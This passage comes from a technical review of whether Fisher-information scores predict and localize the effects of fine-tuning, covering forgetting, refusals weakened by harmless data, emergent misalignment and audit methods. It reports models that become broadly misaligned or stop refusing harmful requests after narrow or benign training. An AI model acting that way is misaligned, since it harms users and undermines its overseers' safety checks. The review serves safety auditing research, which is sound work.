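The paper concludes that the direction of an update predicts forgetting much better than its size. For example, in the 4-billion-weight model trained on fictional facts, MixSD's update had more than twice the squared size of the update from ordinary fine-tuning (63.5 against 28.2), but a lower ratio (0.70 against 0.99). Average accuracy fell by 8.4 points with MixSD and 39.4 with ordinary fine-tuning.

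A large enough update in fairly insensitive directions can evidently do as much damage as a smaller one in sensitive directions. When the smallest model learned the fictional facts through self-distillation, the ratio was only 0.49, but accuracy fell by 51.5 points, more than with ordinary fine-tuning. The squared size of the self-distillation update was about 21 times that of the ordinary fine-tuning update.

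The choice of reference data favoured the ratio, because the researchers computed the diagonal empirical Fisher from 979 examples from the same five benchmarks they used to measure forgetting. This is reasonable if an auditor already knows which skills to check, but they did not test whether a Fisher matrix computed on general text would also predict this forgetting.

The checkpoints are also not independent. The researchers saved them every 10 or 20 training steps, so several can come from the same run, and neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and accuracy. The paper lists four training settings and three tasks for each model size, which makes 12 runs. If the largest model's 40 checkpoints were independent, the 95% interval for its correlation of 0.57 would be roughly 0.31 to 0.75. With an effective sample of 12, the interval would be roughly 0 to 0.86. At that sample size, the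 middle model's correlation of 0.82 would still be clearly positive, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.95.

*MIXSD* also states that the Fisher-weighted change itself correlates with forgetting far more strongly than the size of the update does, but it gives figures only for R and size. Multiplying R by the squared size of the update recovers the Fisher-weighted change, up to a constant for each model. The published figures for the final checkpoints of the 12 runs give these correlations with forgetting:

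| Measure | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio R, ordinary correlation | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Fisher-weighted change, ordinary correlation | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Ratio R, rank correlation | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Fisher-weighted change, rank correlation | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The Fisher-weighted change predicts forgetting poorly in the two larger models when judged by ordinary correlation, mainly because self-distillation produced a few enormous updates that caused only moderate forgetting. Rank correlation is less sensitive to extreme values, and by that measure the Fisher-weighted change does much better than the ratio R in the smallest model and slightly better in the other two. R's result for the largest model depends almost entirely on one run, in which ordinary fine-tuning on trivia gave a ratio of 2.14 and a loss of 41.8 points. Without that run, R's ordinary correlation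 falls from 0.64 to about zero.

Twelve runs are too few to establish which score is better, since a correlation below about 0.58 could easily arise by chance. The figures do show that the two scores can rank the same updates very differently, so the ratio's success is not evidence that the Fisher-weighted change predicts how much behaviour changes.

### Can fine-tuning bend into safety-sensitive directions?

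Springer and colleagues ask why training on harmless data can make a model less safe. They argue that a fine-tuning gradient orthogonal to the directions that matter for refusals protects the model only at the start, because the path of training can curve.

Their derivation treats training as continuous movement downhill on the fine-tuning loss. Let g be the gradient of that loss at the starting weights, H its Hessian there, and t the training time. For small t,

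Δθ ≈ −t g + ½t² Hg

The first term is movement in the initial direction. The second arises because the gradient changes as the weights move. Now let P be the projection onto the safety-sensitive subspace, which consists of the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix computed on safety prompts. If g is orthogonal to this subspace, then Pg = 0 and the first term contributes nothing. The second still moves the weights into the subspace by ½t² PHg. Since the Fisher-weighted change is quadratic in the movement, the contribution from the subspace is

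½ × (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴ / 8

where γ is the length of F^½PHg, the push into the subspace weighted by the model's sensitivity there.

Suppose a model has a task weight u and a safety weight s, both starting at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −u − us. At the start, the gradient is −1 for u and 0 for s, so training moves only u. But once u is positive, increasing s also lowers the loss. After a short time t, u is about t and s is about t²/2. If the Fisher value of s on safety prompts is 4, safety degrades by ½ × 4 × (t²/2)² = t⁴/2. This is 0.00005 nats at t = 0.1 and 0.0008 nats at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies the degradation by 16.

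Springer and colleagues call the requirements for this result the Alignment Instability Condition:

- A few directions contain nearly all of the model's sensitivity on safety prompts.
- The fine-tuning gradient is nearly orthogonal to those directions at the start.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes the weights into those directions, so that γ is above zero.

The proof depends mainly on its curvature requirement, which almost by definition makes the path bend into the sensitive subspace. Springer and colleagues describe the resulting degradation as inevitable, but they do not show that real fine-tuning runs meet this requirement, and they say that computing the necessary second derivatives still takes too much compute. The proof also assumes continuous gradient descent, whereas fine-tuning normally uses Adam on small batches. Finally, it assumes that the base model's responses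 already match the ideal ones, although an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition on how fast the loss of competence grows.

Even under these assumptions, the fourth-power bound doesn't quite follow. The quadratic formula's error can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. Suppose that refusals in the two-weight example depend only on s − u²/2. At the start, they are sensitive to s and not to u, so all three requirements hold. But as training moves u to about t and s to about t²/2, the two effects cancel, and the damage to safety grows only as t⁸. The path has entered the direction that was sensitive at the start, but the sensitive direction has also rotated. Another appendix also requires the path's bending to be stronger than this rotation, which would exclude the example. Springer and colleagues did not measure whether this requirement holds in a language model.

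The fourth-power law is also an odd choice to explain sudden failures, because it describes a decline that is delayed and slow at first. A gradient that overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start causes damage proportional to t², which is much larger than t⁴ when t is small.

Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), including Springer, later restated the result in an abstract that one paper index lists as *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. Their wording fits the mathematics better, because they present the three properties as sufficient conditions under which protection "can fail" and call the Fisher matrix a proxy for the degree of safety degradation.

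Other experiments also suggest that emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly, is not inevitable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early avoided it while retaining over 90% of performance on the task.

### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues then tested whether Fisher information predicts which fine-tuning datasets damage safety. They computed the empirical Fisher of each weight matrix from 100 safe completions in BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Because the full matrix would be too large, they first compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix of random signs. Such a projection roughly preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. They applied the same projection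 to ΔW and computed

Overlap Score = (projected ΔW)ᵀ F (projected ΔW)

Apart from the factor of ½, this is a compressed estimate of the Fisher-weighted change on safety data. It comes closer than the MixSD ratio to answering this section's question.

The eigenvalues of the compressed matrices fell off steeply, which Springer and colleagues take as confirmation that a few directions hold most of the sensitivity. With one gradient for each of 100 completions, a Fisher matrix can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the model or skill, so only the steep fall within those 100 is evidence about safety.

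They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Three were benign: dialogue summaries, mathematics problems and random examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Three were what they call "seemingly benign": risky financial advice, bad medical advice, and 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. The last contained openly harmful answers. Another language model graded the models' responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful).

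| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
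| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had Overlap Scores similar to that of the openly harmful data, and the benign datasets had much lower scores. The selected Alpaca data made both models considerably more harmful, but its scores were not clearly higher than those of the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the diversity of the Alpaca examples may be responsible.

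This exception is a serious problem for the theory, which aims to explain how harmless training data can damage safety. The bad-advice datasets train a model to give harmful answers, so it isn't surprising that they affect safety-sensitive weights. The selected Alpaca examples contain no such answers, and the score did little to indicate the harm they caused. Mathematics problems are a similar case. Fully fine-tuning Qwen on them produced a harmfulness of 3.42, not far below the 3.86 from medical advice, yet Springer and colleagues report a much lower Overlap Score for the benign group, which includes the mathematics problems. The score seems to track the type of dataset better than the harm it caused. Springer and colleagues don't report a correlation between score and harm, and seven datasets per model would be too few to estimate one well.

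The random projection may also have inflated the Overlap Score in proportion to the squared size of the update. On average, projecting to 4,096 dimensions adds about tr(F)‖ΔW‖² / 4096 to the true value of ΔWᵀFΔW (with ΔW written as one long column). For a matrix with 16.8 million weights, this addition is 4,096 times the true score of a random update of the same length. The Overlap Score would therefore mostly measure how far the weights moved, unless the update is strongly aligned with the sensitive directions. Comparing the score with ‖ΔW‖², as the MixSD study did for its ratio, would have shown whether the Fisher matrix added anything, but Springer and colleagues do not report this comparison.

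Under LoRA, the score no longer had a clear relationship with harmfulness, even though harmfulness in the LoRA models ranged from 1.10 to 4.89. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces "intruder dimensions", dominant directions in the weight matrices that differ from those of the base model, and that these make a Fisher matrix computed before fine-tuning a poor guide. This is plausible, and recomputing the matrix on the fine-tuned models would help test it.

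Their other explanation is that LoRA makes the training path bend more strongly into sensitive directions, so predicting the damage requires second derivatives. This is less convincing because the Overlap Score uses the finished update, ΔW, which already includes any such movement. Whatever the cause, the failure matters in practice because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune open models.

None of these experiments tests the fourth-power law. Testing it would require measuring safety at many points early in a training run whose gradient started out orthogonal to the sensitive directions, and checking whether the loss of competence grows as t⁴. Springer and colleagues compared models only after training. They describe the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but computing it requires ΔW, so someone has to fine-tune the model first. An auditor who has both the original and the fine-tuned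 model can compute the score, and could use it to decide which safety tests to run.

### Does a sharper Fisher matrix explain lost refusals?

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how the Fisher matrix itself changes when harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned them on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from zero to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell, but by a much smaller amount.

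For each weight matrix, Guo and colleagues compared the largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher before and after harmless fine-tuning. On safety prompts, the value for the last layer's feed-forward output matrix became 11.2 times as large, while the values in the middle layers fell. On science questions, the same matrix's value became only 1.2 times as large. They conclude that refusals depend on a narrow pathway near the output, which harmless fine-tuning makes fragile.

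The lost refusals could have caused the increase, rather than resulted from it. Guo and colleagues used refusals as the correct answers, and the empirical Fisher shrinks when a model is confident in the correct answer. In the two-token model, lowering the refusal probability from 0.99 to 0.5 makes the empirical value 2,500 times as large. A model that has stopped refusing will therefore tend to have a larger empirical Fisher on refusals, wherever its weights changed. This would also explain why the values were about a hundred times smaller after the safety training than before. It doesn't explain why the values rose only in the last layers, so the pattern across layers may still contain some information.

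An eigenvalue also measures sensitivity, not how far fine-tuning moved the weights. A matrix can become more sensitive even if its own weights stay the same, because changes in earlier layers alter its inputs.

### Comparing the Fisher matrices of two tasks

Another way to predict the effect of fine-tuning is to compare tasks instead of scoring an update. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, measured the alignment between the empirical Fisher matrices of two datasets on the same model:

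alignment = tr(F₁F₂) / (‖F₁‖ ‖F₂‖)

The alignment is 1 if the two matrices are proportional and 0 if every gradient from one dataset is orthogonal to every gradient from the other. Sweeney computed it only for the output head, the matrix that turns the final activations into logits. The gradient there is the outer product of the activations a and the prediction errors e, so the numerator equals

E[(aᵀa′)² (eᵀe′)²]

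where a and e come from one dataset and a′ and e′ from the other. Two datasets can thus have identical activations and still push the weights in unrelated directions, because their errors differ. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, storing even the average outer product of the errors would take about 61 gigabytes per dataset. Sweeney's method, FisherSketch, uses random projections to summarise each dataset in 16 kilobytes.

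Sweeney used these summaries to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 100 text domains, the task was to pick which of 24 candidate datasets would most improve the model's predictions in that domain after LoRA training. The table shows how often each method picked the best dataset.

| Method | Best dataset chosen |
|---|---|
| Fisher alignment | 45.7% |
| Similarity of activations alone | 46.3% |
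| Similarity of errors alone | 41.3% |
| Similarity of perplexity | 28% |
| Random choice | 4.2% |

Choosing datasets by Fisher alignment did far better than chance and achieved 98.4% of the improvement available from the best dataset. But choosing by activations alone, which requires no gradients, achieved the same percentage. For a typical domain, the rank correlation between Fisher alignment and improvement was 0.47.

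A second test removed the information in the activations. Sweeney gave the model identical prompts and varied only the words that stood for the answers, such as "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False". Activation similarity was therefore the same for every pair of tasks, and it found the best source of training data 20% of the time, no better than chance. Fisher alignment found the best source 66.7% of the time, and the errors alone, a simpler component of it, did so 72.2% of the time. Gradient information is clearly useful when two tasks differ only in their answers, but here the full Fisher comparison did not improve on the errors alone.

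Alignment can't show whether one task helps or harms another. If the two-token model gives each token a probability of 50%, training towards the first token and training towards the second produce gradients of equal size and opposite sign. Squaring removes the sign, so the two tasks have an alignment of 1, even though training on one undoes the other. Similarly, high alignment between a fine-tuning dataset and a set of refusal prompts would show that they affect similar directions in the weights, but not whether refusals would become more or less common. Sweeney did not compute a score for an actual update, so using the method in an audit would go beyond that work.

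### From a correlation to a location

Most of these studies relate behaviour to one number for a whole model or dataset. The Overlap Score and the eigenvalues in Guo and colleagues' study are also available for individual blocks or matrices, but even a perfect correlation with behaviour would not show that the highest-scoring block is the source of that behaviour.

Suppose only the change in layer 20 makes a model stop refusing, and someone fine-tunes ten copies of the model with different learning rates. Higher learning rates move the weights further in every layer, so every layer's Fisher-weighted change rises as refusals become rarer. Layer 5's score would then predict the refusal rate about as well as layer 20's. It would also be higher than layer 20's if the model's outputs on the reference data were more sensitive to changes in layer 5's weights.

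The training data can create the same kind of misleading correlation. In the MixSD study, after ordinary fine-tuning on a larger set of fictional facts, the smallest model made errors on general-knowledge questions that largely reflected the content and style of its training data. About 51% of these errors included fictional names from that data, and another 48% were short formulaic answers without reasoning. The unusual training answers could have raised the ratio R by changing some weights and caused these errors by changing others.

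Evidence that a particular group of weights is responsible for a change in behaviour has to come from intervening on those weights. *A Deafening Silence* (2026), for example, distinguishes between measures of how far a group's weights drift and the group's "causal share", which is how much forgetting researchers prevent by freezing only that group during training.

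## Do the weights that Fisher scores pick out carry the change?

The table lists four ways to test whether a group of weights carries a change in behaviour, one of which is to freeze the group during training. S is the suspected part of the model, and Δθ_S is the part of the update in S.

| Test | Procedure | Positive result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grafting | Add Δθ_S to the base model | The behaviour appears | S is sufficient |
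| Reverting | Subtract Δθ_S from the fine-tuned model | The behaviour disappears | This fine-tuned model needs S |
| Freezing | Repeat the fine-tuning with S fixed at its base values | The behaviour never develops | Training needs S to learn the behaviour |
| Planting | Train a behaviour into weights chosen beforehand, then search for them | The search finds them | The search method works on a known location |

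Grafting S produces exactly the same model as reverting everything outside S, so one experiment shows both that S is enough and that the rest of the update is unnecessary. It doesn't show that S is necessary. Suppose fine-tuning moves weights a and b from 0 to 1 and leaves a third weight, c, at 0. Here is how the first three tests of weight a would come out in three imaginary models.

| The behaviour requires | Graft a | Revert a | Freeze a and retrain |
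|---|---|---|---|
| Either a or b | Appears | Remains | Appears |
| Both a and b | Doesn't appear | Disappears | Doesn't appear |
| Either a or c | Appears | Disappears | Appears, through c |

In the last model, a passes the first two tests, but training could have produced the same behaviour without it.

### Grafting a few thousand weights

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, on 13 classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. For each task, they looked for a small set of weights to graft. They started with the weights that had changed most, gave every weight an adjustable switch between its base and fine-tuned values, and set the switches with 100 steps of gradient descent on the task's loss.

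Grafts of at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned models' performance. With the larger training sets, the fine-tuned models averaged 92% on single-sentence tasks and the grafts averaged 91.3%. On tasks that compare two sentences, the averages were 84.3% and 80.9%. At this size, grafting the weights that had changed most worked much worse than grafting the weights found by search. This is compatible with the metacognition study described earlier. The most-changed weights carried most of the improvement in that study, but it grafted 10% of the weights, a thousand times as large a share.

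The search makes the result harder to interpret, because choosing which changes to keep is itself a form of training. *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (Sung, Nair and Raffel, 2021) describes earlier work that adapted models to tasks just by learning which pretrained weights to set to zero, although this worked badly when the selection was very sparse. Panigrahi's search could likewise have found a combination of changes that works but that the fine-tuned model didn't particularly depend on. Reverting the weights it selected to their pretrained values in the fine-tuned model would test this.

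Small grafts also don't always exist. Panigrahi and colleagues trained most of their models with ordinary gradient descent. When they used AdamW, they found no sparse graft that performed well unless they had penalised the total movement of the weights during fine-tuning. Since most fine-tuning today uses Adam or AdamW, an auditor can't assume that a few thousand weights will carry a behaviour, even with a good ranking.

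### When freezing and reverting disagree

*A Deafening Silence* reports a freezing experiment on six language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The researchers trained each model on Korean text and measured forgetting as the rise in its loss on English and code. They then repeated the training many times, freezing a different group of weights each time. They grouped the weights by location into input embeddings, output embeddings (the rows of the output matrix, one for each token) and the rest of the network, which they call the body. They also grouped them by √v̂, Adam's running root-mean-square gradient for each weight.

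Because v̂ is close to a batched empirical Fisher score on the new Korean text, the group with the lowest √v̂ contains the weights that a Fisher ranking on that text would put last. The table shows how much forgetting the researchers prevented by freezing parts of this group in five of the models.

| Frozen weights | Forgetting prevented |
|---|---|
| Output embeddings, lowest √v̂ | 31% to 51% |
| Input embeddings, lowest √v̂ | −1.5% to 1.4% |
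| Body, lowest √v̂ | −1.3% to 2.7% |
| Body, as many weights as in the first row | 0.4% to 12.3% |

The second row covers only four models because the fifth uses the same weights for input and output embeddings. Freezing the output embeddings did not make the models worse at learning Korean. The sixth and smallest model forgot almost everything at its usual learning rate, so the researchers retrained it at a lower one. At that rate, freezing the output embeddings prevented 68.8% of forgetting.

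The paper attributes the result to how Adam updates tokens that rarely appear in the new text. At every position, training slightly lowers the score of each token that didn't come next. For an absent English token, the gradient is tiny but keeps pointing the same way. Adam divides it by an equally tiny √v̂, so the token's embedding moves almost as far as one with a large gradient. This movement hardly affects predictions on Korean text but greatly affects those on English text. A Fisher-weighted change computed on English text might rank these embeddings highly, though the study did not test this.

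Freezing the output embeddings prevented up to half of the forgetting, but editing the drifted embeddings after training recovered less than 5% of it. This may be because other weights had adapted to the drift. Suppose forgetting equals (a − b)², where a is the movement of an output embedding and b is the movement of a weight deeper in the network. Training moves a to 2, and b moves to 1 because this partly offsets a on the new data. Forgetting is then (2 − 1)² = 1, and resetting a to 0 leaves it at (0 − 1)² = 1. If a had been frozen during training, b would have had nothing to offset and would have stayed at 0, so there would have been no forgetting. An auditor who relied only on reverting weights would wrongly rule out a, even though its movement started the forgetting.

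The result of a freezing test also depends on the training data and on how one groups the weights. When the researchers fine-tuned two Pythia models on English instructions instead, freezing all the output embeddings prevented less than 3% of forgetting, while freezing the feed-forward layers prevented 28% in one model and 40% in the other. With Korean instructions, freezing all the output embeddings of the smaller Pythia model increased forgetting by 3.7%, but slowing the updates to those embeddings only where √v̂ was low reduced it by 29.8%. Testing only the whole output matrix would have missed the effect of some of its rows.

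### Searching for a planted change

The tests so far cannot measure how often a method finds the right place, because nobody knows the right place in advance. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, solved this by choosing the place themselves. They took 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a small random set of neurons across the feed-forward layers and trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence. A search method then selected a fixed percentage of the neurons in every layer, and its score was the share of the randomly picked neurons it found.

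They compared five methods, none of them based on Fisher information. One switches neurons off to see which matter most, one uses the strength of their activations, and one uses Integrated Gradients. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks and learn which neurons the model needs. All five could find the planted neurons to some extent, and Hard Concrete did best.

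A second benchmark used passages that models had memorised during pretraining, whose location in the model is unknown. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the memorised tokens on average. It also impaired recall of other memorised passages, so the neurons weren't specific to one text. The two benchmarks ranked the five methods in the same order, which suggests that a method's performance on planted changes is some guide to its performance on natural ones.

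None of the studies described here has measured how well a Fisher method recovers the known location of a fine-tuning change. Running this benchmark on a Fisher method would help, but it would not be a good test of an audit that compares two models. Only the planted weights changed, so an auditor could find them all by subtracting one model from the other.

A harder version would add a decoy. The experimenter would train a behaviour into one random set of weights and something harmless into another set of the same size, then give the auditor the combined update and ask which set produces the behaviour. The experimenter would vary how far each set moved, and compare the Fisher-weighted ranking with one ranking by movement and another by gradient times movement. Computing the Fisher ranking both on prompts that elicit the behaviour and on general text would show how much the ranking depends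 on the reference data.

### Fisher scores for choosing what to train

Most evidence on Fisher selection comes from a different problem, fine-tuning a model by changing only a few of its weights. Sung and colleagues computed empirical Fisher scores on the new task before training, then trained only the weights with the highest scores. They used BERT-large, which has 330 million weights, and GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks.

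| Weights trained | Share of weights | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 82.5 |
| Highest Fisher scores | 0.5% | 82.6 |
| Chosen during training (Diff Pruning) | 0.5% | 81.5 |
| Random | 0.5% | 76.8 |
| Highest Fisher scores | 0.08% | 81.3 |
| Biases only | 0.08% | 81.2 |

Fisher selection matched full fine-tuning and clearly beat random selection. Three tasks account for about four-fifths of its lead over random selection, and on one task, rating how similar two sentences are, the random weights did better (87.7 against 86.5). At the smaller size, Fisher selection did no better than training the biases (the constants a layer adds to its outputs), which requires no scores. The comparison did not include selecting weights by their size or by how far they would move. True and empirical Fisher scores performed almost identically, so the distinction may matter less for this purpose than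 for estimating KL divergence.

Sung and colleagues also trained an image classifier from scratch while updating 0.5% of its weights. Accuracy was 90.5% when they recomputed the scores and chose new weights every epoch, but 78.5% when they kept the first selection throughout. Updating random weights, chosen again every epoch, still gave 74.8%. Scores from the start of training can therefore lose most of their usefulness when the model changes a lot. Fine-tuning usually changes a model less, and a fixed selection worked well there.

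In *FISH-Tuning*, Xue, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the same method to choose weights inside LoRA's thin matrices. On the smaller BERT-base model, they compared the highest-scoring weights with random ones and with the lowest-scoring ones. The table gives average GLUE scores.

| Share of model trained | Highest Fisher | Random | Lowest Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0057% | 68.90 | 68.74 | 66.71 |
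| 0.0099% | 72.25 | 69.62 | 67.93 |
| 0.0142% | 72.64 | 71.89 | 71.86 |
| 0.0184% | 72.91 | 72.92 | 72.65 |

In these comparisons, the advantage over random selection ranges from zero to 2.6 points. It was much larger when Qwen2.5-7B was trained to solve GSM8K mathematics problems using only 1% of the LoRA weights. With the highest-scoring weights, the model had almost finished improving after one pass through the data. With random weights it took about seven passes, and with the lowest-scoring weights its accuracy stayed at zero.

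Xue and colleagues also compared their method with something close to a magnitude baseline, LoRI, which fixes one of LoRA's matrices at random values and selects entries of the other by magnitude. On Qwen2.5-7B, Fisher selection scored higher at three of five sparsity levels, but its average was slightly lower (78.1 against 78.5). The two methods differ in more than the selection rule, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of Fisher scores, but it gives no reason to think they beat magnitude by much.

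The evidence for choosing whole layers is weaker. In *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders*, Lodha, Belapurkar and colleagues (2023) ranked BERT's layers by their Fisher scores on 100 examples and trained only the top one to five. The results were within five percentage points of full fine-tuning on most tasks, but worse on several others, including judging whether one sentence implies another. The main comparison is with full fine-tuning, not with random layers or the layers that change most, so any five layers might have done about as well.

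Pang and colleagues trained only the layers that change their input most, and compared this with training the same number of random layers. Their criterion has a rank correlation of between 0.76 and 0.91 with empirical Fisher scores. On Llama-3.2-1B, training the selected layers gave average scores of 52.2% in mathematics and 31.8% on common-sense questions, which measure how much the model retained. Training random layers gave 51.4% and 27.1%. The advantage is small in mathematics and larger in retention. But they did not train a model on layers chosen by Fisher scores, so the evidence for Fisher selection is indirect.

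### A good place to train may not be where fine-tuning acted

There is a simple reason why training the highest-scoring weights works. If g_i is the slope of the task's loss with respect to weight i, and a small gradient step of size η changes only the weights in S, then the loss falls by about

η Σ g_i², summed over the weights in S

For a given number of weights, choosing those with the largest g_i² gives the fastest initial improvement. Empirical Fisher scores tend to be high where g_i² is large, so they pick out weights that can learn the task quickly by themselves.

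In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights with the highest Fisher scores don't carry the change by themselves. Suppose a model has 200,000 weights. The top 0.5%, or 1,000 weights, have a gradient of 10 each, and the other 199,000 have a gradient of 1. With gradient descent, each weight's contribution to the first step's improvement is proportional to its squared gradient, so the top weights account for 100,000 of 299,000 units, or about a third. Adam moves every weight by roughly the same distance, so each contribution is proportional to the gradient itself, and the top weights account for 10,000 of 209,000 units, or about 5%. Training only the top 0.5% could still work very well, even though the other weights contributed about 95% of the improvement in the ordinary run with Adam.

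Panigrahi and colleagues found an example of this mismatch. Training only a model's biases works almost as well as full fine-tuning. On judging whether a passage answers a question, bias-only training scored 87.8% and full fine-tuning scored 88.0%. But when they fully fine-tuned a model and looked for a graft among its biases, they found none that worked well. The biases could have learned the task, but full fine-tuning had put the skill in other weights.

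Lodha and colleagues computed the Fisher ranking of BERT's layers before fine-tuning and at four points during it, and the ranking hardly changed. They present this as an advantage because it lets people choose the layers in advance. But it is also a problem for auditors, because the ranking contains almost no information about what fine-tuning did. The circuits in the Mistral and Llama study described earlier did change during fine-tuning, so stable Fisher rankings don't imply that the computation stayed in the same place.

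These objections apply to the Fisher score F_ii. The Fisher-weighted change also depends on how far each weight moved, so it could differ between two fine-tuning runs even if the Fisher scores were identical. None of the selection experiments used this measure, because they had to choose the weights before any had moved.

### Does a correct location tell you where to edit?

Researchers often check a claimed location by editing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption behind this check. They used a method called Causal Tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", the method adds noise to the words "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". It then restores the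 original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

They next edited a single feed-forward matrix to replace each fact with a false one, and repeated this at different layers. If facts are best edited where they are stored, edits should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing results. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

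Part of the reason may be that almost every edit worked. The average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the tracing results to explain. However, Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also designed an editing task, similar to Causal Tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise. On this task, the tracing results predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer mattered far more.

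The study did not test Fisher scores, but like the earlier study of 16 attention heads, it undermines any attempt to validate a location by editing alone. Hase and colleagues still consider Causal Tracing a reasonable way to study where facts are stored, even though it doesn't predict where an edit will work.

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) partly answer this question in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They tried to make GPT-Neo, a 125-million-weight model, forget paragraphs it had memorised without changing its other outputs. They computed the gradient of an objective that combined both aims, then trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. After ten steps, this had removed more of the memorised text and disturbed other text less than training all the weights, while training a random 0.1% failed. Replacing a memorised paragraph with an altered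 version was harder than erasing it, but training the selected weights still worked about as well as training all of them.

In this case, the choice of location clearly mattered for editing. But the researchers selected the weights using the same objective they then trained on, so we would expect quick progress there from the formula above. Their result shows that large gradients identify good places to edit. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that a method designed to find where a fact is stored doesn't identify good places to edit. Chang and colleagues responded to the dispute by scoring methods on whether they find the planted weights, not on whether editing those weights works.

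### Could fine-tuning have used other weights?

If an editor can change a fact in many layers, training may also be able to produce the same behaviour in many places. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) investigated this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where narrow training on bad advice led to broadly misaligned answers. Nadaf first looked for directions in the base model's activations that represent what kind of person is speaking. He gave the model identical responses after instructions that described the speaker as reckless or as cautious, and kept the directions in which its activations differed most.

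Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The intervention also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was being trained on, so it may have removed the ability to imitate any bad character rather than misalignment specifically.

Nadaf then left the activations alone and blocked weight updates along the same directions. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, almost the same as the 26.7% without the constraint. When Nadaf instead allowed updates only along these directions, the rate was 11.5%. Updates along these directions could therefore produce some misalignment, but they weren't necessary for it.

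This is weaker evidence against a unique location than it looks. Nadaf found that these weight directions overlap with the direction of misalignment about as much as chance would predict, so the constraint may have blocked directions that ordinary fine-tuning hardly uses. Nadaf's reverting test has the same problem. Subtracting this component from the updates of three misaligned models did not make them any less misaligned, but the component made up only 0.3% of the update, so removing it would probably not have mattered much even if misalignment were concentrated somewhere else.

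A second constraint is a better test because it blocks directions that fine-tuning demonstrably uses. Nadaf extracted eight weight directions that the updates of the three misaligned models shared. Fine-tuning puts about a hundred times as much of its update in these directions as chance would predict. When Nadaf blocked a new fine-tuning run from using them, the misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. A more sensitive measure, based on the log-probabilities of misaligned and aligned answers, fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 when Nadaf blocked random directions instead. The effect is probably real but small, and its statistical significance is borderline when each prompt is treated as a single observation. Blocking the shared directions also made the model much worse at portraying a bad character on request.

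Nadaf did not use Fisher scores to choose any of these directions, and all the experiments used one model. But a Fisher analysis might select directions like the eight shared ones, since the loss curved about seven times as strongly along them as along random ones. In this model, fine-tuning favoured a few sensitive directions but could produce nearly as much misalignment without them. So even if a Fisher ranking identified the weights responsible for misalignment in a finished model, freezing those weights might not prevent it in the next one.

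## What can an audit that compares two models take from Fisher scores?

An auditor usually sees a model after someone else has trained it, so the choice of method depends on what the developer has released.

| The auditor has | What Fisher methods can do with it |
|---|---|
| Access to outputs only | Nothing |
| The fine-tuned weights only | Measure sensitivity, but not what changed |
| Both sets of weights and ordinary text | Compute the Fisher-weighted change of each weight (diagonal) or direction (K-FAC) on that text |
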